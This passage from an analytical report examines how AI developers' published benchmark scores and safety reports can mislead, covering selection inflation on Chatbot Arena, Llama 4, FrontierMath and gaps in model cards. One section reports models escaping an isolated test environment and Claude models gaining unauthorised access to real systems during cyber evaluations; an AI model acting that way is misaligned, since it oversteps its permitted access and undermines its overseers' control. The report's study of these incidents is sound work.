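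The truth of the warning is easier to check than the motive behind it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, significantly so on simulated attacks with many steps. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) point out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.5 did worse than Mythos Preview on TLO, but each model made only ten attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. The institute's tests make it hard to dismiss the warning as mere marketing, but they don't show why Anthropic issued it, because a true warning can also be good for business.

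Anthropic's costs included up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, since it was giving away its own service. Publicity and new customers are outside rewards in Ding's sense, so the guarantee that a voluntary warning makes everyone safer doesn't apply here.

It is also unclear whether the warning accelerated anyone. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, and OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme for cybersecurity work within a week, but that programme had been running since February. Ding concedes that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Mathematics offers a clearer case of pursuit. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere,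 and those rumours included no safety warning.

Rivals can also respond to a warning by becoming more careful. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, encouraged other developers to do the same.

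### Stronger models inside the companies

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that the companies had struggled to make the models safe enough to release, and that some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

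Scores for the public models therefore understate what these companies can build, but that doesn't mean the companies are trying to look weak. The sources said the models were withheld for safety, and some feared that executives would put profits first and release them anyway. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The account comes largely from unnamed employees, who may know what a model can do without knowing all the reasons for a decision about it.

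Both companies have also publicized what their hidden models can do. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A developer can advertise mathematical results like these without releasing the model or publishing its scores on hacking or weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* was also selective. It included notes on its coverage of unreleased models, but identified one of the systems it assessed only as "Model 2".

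Who sees a developer's test results would be better evidence of its motive than the size of the gap between its internal and public models. A developer worried mainly about rivals would show officials the results it kept from the public. One worried mainly about regulation would keep them from officials too, but might show them to a few large customers under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's talks with US officials about Mythos Preview fit a worry about rivals better than a worry about regulation, but outsiders don't know what the officials saw.

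## How much does publishing the best of many versions inflate a score?

A developer often finishes training with several candidate versions of a model and can test them all in private, then publish only the best result. The published score will tend to overstate what the model can do, even if every number in the developer's records is accurate. Wang and colleagues' game rules out this kind of selection.

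### How luck turns into a higher score

If a model can answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind, it may score slightly above or below 80% on a benchmark of 500 such questions, depending on which ones are included. The typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A single score is still right on average.

Now suppose the developer has 27 equally good versions whose chance errors are independent. The highest score will average about 2.0 standard errors above the true level, or about 83.6% when the true level is 80%. This upward bias is called selection inflation. If a rival tests only one version of an equally good model, the developer's highest score will beat the rival's 27 times in 28, because each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

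In practice the errors are correlated, because the versions answer the same 500 questions and share most of their training. Questions that happen to suit one version probably suit the others too. Shared luck raises or lowers every score together, so a developer who picks the highest gains only from luck that differs between versions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 27 versions scores about 0.6 standard errors too high, or 1.1 points in this example.

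| Versions tested | Inflation if independent | At a correlation of 0.5 | At a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

Inflation grows more slowly as versions are added. Publishing the best of five versions gives more than half the inflation of publishing the best of 27, and going from 27 to 100 adds only another half a standard error. Lengthening the test from 500 to 2,000 questions halves the standard error, and therefore the inflation in points.

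If the versions differ in quality, part of the best one's lead is real. Suppose their true abilities vary by 1.8 points, as much as the chance errors do. The best of 27 then scores about 5.1 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, so the inflation is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 points for equally good versions. In general, luck's share of the lead equals its share of the variance between scores.

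### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead over another model means winning about 57% of votes against it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

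The leaderboard's operators left private tests out of the data they released. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. By this count, Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, Google tested ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

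A model's answer about who trained it is imperfect evidence. Some of the operators' own experimental systems replied that OpenAI or Google had trained them. One version attributed to Meta named Meta or its Llama models in 73 replies, but two others did so only once each. The operators listed several of the paper's claims that they disputed, and the count of 27 was not among them.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they estimated the gain by simulation. The text of their paper puts it at about 50 points from testing 20 versions that differ in quality, though a summary box still gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determined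 the result. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of deriving them from votes.

The two sides are closer than these figures suggest. If all the versions are identical and each gets 3,000 votes, the standard error of each score is about 6.3 points. The paper's approximate formula, which runs high, then puts the inflation for the best of 50 at 17.7 points. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, not far from the operators' 11. For the best of 27, it is about 13 points, equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equal model instead of 50%.

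The larger estimates depend on real differences between versions. In one of the paper's examples, the versions' true scores vary by 20 points, and the best of 50 gains about 56 points by the paper's formula, or 47 by the exact calculation. Luck accounts for only about 9% of the variance, so about 4 of the 47 points are inflation. The other 43 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters for the chosen version.

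The paper attributes the whole gain to selection bias and notes that more votes would not remove it. LMArena replied that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. That is a fair answer for readers who want to know which released model Arena's voters like most, but it's less convincing for those who read the score as a measure of general ability, because the version these voters prefer may not be the best at other work. Differences in how many versions developers test can also distort comparisons between them. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer submits several versions and the stronger family's developer submits only one.

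The researchers also ran a small test on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from that noise.

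Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the study relied on its models and data. LMArena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many private versions as the system had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It also wrote that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

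### Learning from the test as well as choosing

Each private version also gives its developer questions from Arena's users. When the researchers went from one version to three, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data beat a reference model 23.5% of the time. The copy trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7% of the time, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, all three scored between 64% and 67%, and the copy without Arena data did best.

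LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge and that the result is not reliable evidence about votes on the live site. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of question without becoming more knowledgeable in general. A developer that trains on what it learns from each private test can therefore gain more than the inflation table shows, because the table covers only choosing among finished versions.

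### What happened with Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had tested 27 private versions before it published one model on the leaderboard, where it ranked second. That model was an experimental version tuned to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said they were updating their policies to prevent such confusion in future.

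The problem goes beyond selection inflation when a developer publishes the score of a version it doesn't release. Readers may then learn very little about the product from the score, whereas the released version's own score may be only a few points too high.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The interview was published in January 2026, when he was leaving the company. Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, paraphrases him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun had fallen out with Meta over its research direction, but he had a senior position there and was admitting something embarrassing about his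 own employer. He didn't say which benchmarks the team had treated this way or how much the scores had changed.

Picking the best version for each benchmark separately inflates scores much more than picking one version for all of them. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions and ten benchmarks, and that chance errors are independent and of equal size. If it picks the version with the best average, each of its ten scores is on average about 0.6 standard errors too high, because a version that is lucky on one benchmark is often unlucky on another. If it picks the best version for each benchmark, each score is on average about 2 standard errors too high, and probably no single version achieved all ten.

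### How the leaderboard changed its rules

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to stop developers from withdrawing scores, to cap the number of private versions and to make developers disclose how many they had tested. The operators instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had collected another 2,000 votes.

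Fresh votes help because the luck that made a version look best doesn't carry over to them, so a score based only on new votes would have no selection inflation. But if the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the inflation fades slowly. A model that was chosen on 3,000 early votes would keep 60% of its inflation after 2,000 new ones, and would need 27,000 new votes to get down to 10%. The limit of ten versions was also generous, since the best of ten has about three quarters of the inflation of the best of 27.

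The site, now called Arena, has since dropped that limit. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, the score of any model tested anonymously before its release stays preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. Another rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that shows a model on the site shortly before launch to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it turns out to differ.

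Developers may still test several private versions, subject to capacity, and withdraw any of them. Arena sends the results only to the developer, so leaderboard readers still can't see how many private versions a listed model beat.

### How many hidden versions could a lead survive?

A reader who knew how many versions the developer had tried, and how similar they were, could subtract the expected inflation from the score. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell whether a score of 83.6% on the 500-question benchmark came from a single version with a true ability of 83.6%, the best of 27 closely related versions with a true ability of 82.5%, or the best of 27 independent versions with a true ability of 80%. Unlike the noise in a garbled metric, the error from publishing only the best version favours the developer on average.

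In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many versions a developer could have tried before its published lead over a given rival stopped being convincing, rather than guessing how many it did try.

They first assume that every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival's model, the case in which luck can mislead most. They then calculate the chance that the best of k such versions would outscore the rival by at least the published margin. If that chance is 5% or less, the lead survives k hidden versions. The largest k that passes depends on how closely the versions' scores correlate. Their "sensitivity curve" shows this k for each minimum correlation a reader is willing to assume.

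On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely available models, the top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. A single version only as good as the rival would get a lead that large by luck about once in 220 tries. The crudest correction for publishing the best of many versions multiplies that chance by the number of versions, which keeps it below 5% for up to 11 versions. Luck adds less to the best score when versions are similar, so the chance stays below 5% for up to 13 versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.42, 17 if the minimum is 0.56, and 27 if it is about 0.69.

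Even these figures are generous, because they assume the margin's standard error and the winner's correlation with its rival are known. Both are estimated from the winner's own results, which selection may also have affected. When Yang and Chen allow for this, the lead survives selection from only eight versions if the minimum correlation is 0.56. To survive selection from 27, it needs a minimum of about 0.85. Among the public model families they compared on this leaderboard's combined score, the highest minimum was 0.79. A developer's private versions could be more alike than that, but nobody outside the company can check.

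The curve uses the minimum correlation because the average can understate the developer's chance of a lucky score. If 26 versions are near copies and one is quite different, the average correlation is high, but the different version still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation counts

Yang and Chen found that it's easy to measure the wrong correlation between versions of a model. They trained five versions of a small Qwen2.5 model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions and checked how often the versions got the same ones right, the correlation was about 0.90. But the leaderboard ranks models by their average score across benchmarks, weighted equally, and the correlation of that average was only 0.46.

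The difference comes from the sizes of the two tests. MMLU supplies 91% of the questions, so it largely determines the pooled figure, and the versions correlate at 0.94 on it. But because MMLU is so long, its score varies little by chance. The much shorter GSM8K accounts for about 91% of the chance variation in the average score, and the versions correlate at only 0.40 on it. Weighting the two correlations by their shares of the chance variation gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or about 0.45, close to the measured figure.

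For 27 versions, a correlation of 0.90 implies an inflation of 0.63 standard errors, while a correlation of 0.46 implies 1.47. A reader who used the pooled figure of 0.90 when the correlation was 0.46 would miss more than half of the inflation.

Even the correlation of the ranked score depends on what counts as luck. It is 0.46 if chance decides which individual questions end up in the test. MMLU's questions fall into 57 subjects, and if chance instead decides which subjects the test covers, the correlation of the same five versions' average scores rises to 0.92. Both assumptions are defensible, so even someone with full access to the versions would have to choose one before correcting the score.

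### Most neighbouring ranks were too close to call

Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Before any correction for hidden versions, the higher-ranked model's lead was small enough to put down to chance in 391 of the pairs. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and chance would produce a lead at least that large 43% of the time between two equally good models.

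Only three leads were large enough for hidden selection to matter. Two of these leads were no longer supported after assuming 27 hidden versions with a minimum correlation of 0.56. The third was between two models too similar for the main method to apply, but it passed the cruder correction. On the leaderboard's second version, one of the top five models led by 3.01 standard errors, and its lead survived every correction in the main comparison.

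A failed test means that the benchmark can't distinguish the two models, though one may still be better. Models many places apart can still differ clearly. The audit covers freely available models on one leaderboard. The figure of 27 hidden versions comes from a different one, Chatbot Arena, so it isn't evidence that anyone used hidden versions on the audited leaderboard. Still, a buyer choosing between neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard should usually treat them as tied, and should worry about hidden versions mainly when the lead looks convincing.

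The curves also assume that the developer fixed its set of versions before it saw any results. They may not hold if it used each score to decide how to train the next version, as private testing on Arena allows. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of versions and a record of when they fixed the set, though they concede that a declared number proves little by itself. Retesting the chosen version on new questions would instead give an unbiased score, however many versions the developer tried.

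## What do developers' own reports leave out or leave vague?

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a model report, also called a model card or system card, that describes how it tested the model and what it found. Researchers have compared these reports with lists of what an outsider would need to know to judge the results, and found many gaps. Some gaps make the developer look better, while others seem to come more from haste and the lack of an agreed format.

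### Three reports on weapons-related tests

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports published between April and June 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked at the benchmarks each company used to check whether its model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They scored the reports against STREAM, a checklist all three researchers had helped write, and gave the companies a chance to object.

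At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but the reporting on any single test met fewer. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

None of the companies met the other seven criteria. These included giving a sample question, saying what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and fully describing the elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation.

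There are good reasons for some of these omissions. Reed and colleagues suggest that test questions and elicitation methods might help an attacker, that the methods may be commercially valuable, and that future models might train on published questions. Security explains why a report is incomplete, but not why it lacks even one redacted example, since a company can publish a question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. A company can also show its full elicitation methods to an outside party who vouches for them.

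All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google reported confidence intervals but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. These omissions don't seem strategic, since each company left out something that a competitor had published, evidently safely. The reports most likely differed because the companies had no common standard. STREAM came out only after these reports.

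Google's omission of expert scores did matter, though. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. A developer that wanted to play down a dangerous ability would leave out this comparison, but Google's later precautions with the related Gemini 2.5 Deep Think suggest that it wasn't trying to hide the ability.

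The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it was. The reports are also old by the field's standards, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### A wider index, and a fall in scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* grades 13 companies on 100 indicators. Most of these cover things other than test results, such as training data, energy use and how many people use a model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six or fewer. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

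The fall is partly due to changes in the index itself. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the 2025 edition added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also graded some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

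Companies were fairly willing to publish evaluation results, but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This is a serious gap, because a model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers.

By the unravelling argument, developers with little overlap should want to say so, and readers should then be suspicious of those that stay silent. One reason this hasn't happened may be that any statement about training data carries a legal risk, regardless of the amount of overlap. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A fixed penalty of this kind can keep even good results hidden, as in the earlier example where a developer lost 10 points by publishing.

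### Reports that come late or not at all

OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on o3 and Claude 4 on the day they launched the models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card on 16 April. The version of the card that Reed and colleagues examined dates from 27 June. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

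Three of these gaps appear to have different causes. Google called its first release experimental, OpenAI judged which models need a report, and xAI had a finished product on sale for six weeks. Haste probably contributed, since companies sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release. But developers set their own launch dates, so the shortage of time is partly their choice. Safety results published after release come too late for customers who have already adopted the model.

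A late report is also weak evidence of a bad result. If developers delayed reports mainly to hide bad news, late reports should contain worse results than those published on time, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Numbers that readers can't interpret

A prompt report full of scores can still be uninformative. The simplest problem is a score without an error bar. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test that short, a model that could answer half of all such questions would usually score between a third and two thirds, depending on luck. Readers can at least work out this range if the company states the number of questions. They can do the same for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts at the simulated cyberattack TLO. That result is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

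A change in the format of a test can be harder to notice. On the virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format therefore hid an improvement in a dangerous ability from anyone who relied on the headline figure. This looks like an unlucky choice, because OpenAI stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

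Tools can change a score just as much. When OpenAI announced o4-mini, it reported 99.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, for the model with access to a Python interpreter. It warned readers not to compare this with scores for models without tools. The warning was correct, but people can easily leave it out when they copy the number into a chart.

Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of leading models, released a second version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. A developer that quotes a FrontierMath score without saying which version or which of the two difficulty levels it used omits a detail that could easily change the result by several points. Epoch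 AI publishes its own settings in full, including a limit of one million tokens per problem and the tools the model may use.

Faulty questions give developers a fair reason to report on only part of a benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks, such as wrong answer keys or instructions that omit something the marking requires. The true share may be lower, because only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings matched faults that people had confirmed under the strict standard, although the lists of confirmed faults were incomplete. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, by 9.9%.

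A developer that drops broken tasks and one that drops tasks its model failed will therefore both report higher scores. Readers can tell them apart only if the developer names the tasks it dropped and would have dropped them whatever the model's answers. OpenAI took a cleaner approach in early 2026 when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified altogether and published its reasons, with two faulty tasks as examples. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' agent had flagged the same two tasks without having seen OpenAI's post. OpenAI's missing SWE-bench Verified score thus has a documented and innocent explanation, though a developer is more likely to look for faults in a benchmark once its models have stopped improving on it.

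The vaguest part of many reports is the conclusion. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. In 2026 it called its verdict on Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons uncertain, which is no more precise. It had set no threshold for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so no score could have counted as a pass or a fail.

None of the reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated in advance what evidence would have led to a different verdict. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI has set "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained how it would combine the results into a verdict. They had some reason not to, since no one yet knows how much weight a given biology test deserves. The vagueness doesn't always favour the developer, since a verdict of "cannot rule out" led Anthropic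 to adopt more safeguards.

### When outsiders run the same test

The obvious check on a published score is to run the test again. Outside scores often come out lower, as these cases show.

| Model and test | Developer's score | Outside score | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% | Test settings |
| o1 on the virology test | 59% | 35% | Answer format, some questions |
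| o3 on the virology test | 59% | 44% | Answer format, some questions |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Model version, computing budget, set of problems |

GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran it 16 times on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average score was 10 points below Anthropic's figure, with a margin of error of 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but can't say which ones, because those who publish benchmark results often don't report the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

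Not all of the 10 points should be counted as inflation. Epoch AI uses the same simple prompt for every model, which makes models easier to compare but may not bring out the best in any of them. It is also strict about format. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to present its answers in the required form. Developers know how to prompt their own models and have a strong incentive to do it well.

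A developer's score can exceed an outsider's because of better elicitation or because of inflation. Better elicitation reveals an ability that a skilled user could also get from the model. An inflated score overstates what anyone could get from it, for example because the model had seen the questions or because the developer published the best of many attempts. An outsider can separate the two by rerunning the test with the developer's exact prompt, tools and budget. If the scores then match, the gap came from elicitation, but if the outsider's score still falls short, and especially if it falls further on new questions of equal difficulty, inflation is the better explanation. Outsiders can't run this check unless the developer discloses its settings, so missing elicitation details are more damaging than most of the other gaps.

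Government institutes provide fewer such comparisons. When they build their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute has done with simulated network attacks, they learn something new about the model but don't check the developer's published numbers.

### The FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over a developer's score concerned OpenAI's result on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models managed about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

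The following month a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the change and reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI then published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which states that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's role. It asked for this permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

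Epoch AI's staff were not entirely consistent about the held-back set. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu described it as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that it was still in development. Besiroglu also admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI's side denied having trained on FrontierMath or having used it to guide the development of o1 or o3.

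Several readers of the post pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems doesn't cover every way of using them. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score, without ever training it on a solution. The 50 held-back problems could reveal only a large effect. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems and 10% of the held-back ones, the gap would be about three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. If it solved 18% of the held-back ones, the gap would be little more than one standard error.

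Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Three things had changed since December. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said the figure of over 25% came from aggressive computing settings. The model was also different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version, said every released version of o3 used less computing than that one, and OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use. The set of problems had also grown from 180 to 290, according to BusinessGhana.

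OpenAI's own December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%. Glazer noted that the announcements of both o3 and the smaller o3-mini gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini. Glazer didn't know exactly how OpenAI had produced the higher scores, but suggested some mixture of extreme amounts of computing, tools and picking the most common of many answers. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that level of performance from the model.

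Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and is a sign of powerful companies using benchmarks for their own ends. This is a fair criticism of the secrecy, because a high score is worth more on a test that people believe no AI company has seen, and OpenAI decided when people would learn that it had seen this one. The argument is much weaker as an explanation of the gap between 25% and 10%, which the computing budget and the change of model adequately explain. OpenAI led with a result that its customers couldn't reproduce, though a careful reader could have found the lower one.

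Both scores came from a test that was corrected in June 2026. Epoch AI now reports that about two in five of the problems needed correcting or removing.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers publish?

Individual cases can't show whether developers as a group train for the tests they plan to report, or report only the tests that suit them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the most direct attempt to measure this, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found very little.

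They assume that each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

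The researchers then divided the benchmarks into published and unpublished groups. A benchmark counted as published if at least one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had ever reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, which left nine published ones to compare with ten unpublished ones. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, including one benchmark in both estimates as a common reference point, and repeated this with different reference benchmarks.

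On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published benchmarks, a gap equal to two to three months of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it would raise a score from 50% to 53%. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the researchers also split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each reference benchmark. Random splits produced a gap as large as the real one in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the reference. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically.

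This is good evidence that published scores are not mostly for show, because the gap should have been much larger if models did brilliantly on famous benchmarks and poorly on obscure ones. But with 19 benchmarks, the statistical test had little power. Judging from its average p-value of 0.22, the gap would have had to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.3 units, or about four to six months of progress, to be significant. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a gap too small to detect could still change their order if some developers gained more from it than others.

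The method also misses some of the behaviour in question. It counts a benchmark as published for every developer once one developer has reported it. If Google left out a poor result on a test that OpenAI had once reported, the test would stay in the published group and the omission would not affect the comparison. Internal tests that no outsider has heard of, which are the subject of the agency game, don't appear in the comparison.

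The study also does not detect exaggeration in a press release when its data contain someone else's measurement. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, had run three of the nine published benchmarks, including FrontierMath. For o3, the study would contain Epoch AI's FrontierMath result rather than OpenAI's 25%.

The formula also can't reveal training for a particular benchmark if that training raises every model by the same amount on the capability scale. The fit would treat the benchmark as easier, because raising every C by some amount has the same effect on the scores as lowering D by that amount. Only training that helps some models more than others can produce a gap between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found some signs of such differences: Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell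 where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers read this as weak evidence that the companies have different priorities. A developer whose models really are better at programming has an honest reason to advertise a programming benchmark.

Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study and employs the other two authors. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the comparison with more benchmarks or a stricter definition of "published".

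### What developers say about their own silence

Hardly any of this evidence bears directly on motive. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by interviewing ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. They also audited 186 reports that developers had published at release, grading each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a result with enough detail to understand it). The audit covered bias, privacy, energy use and similar matters, not capability.

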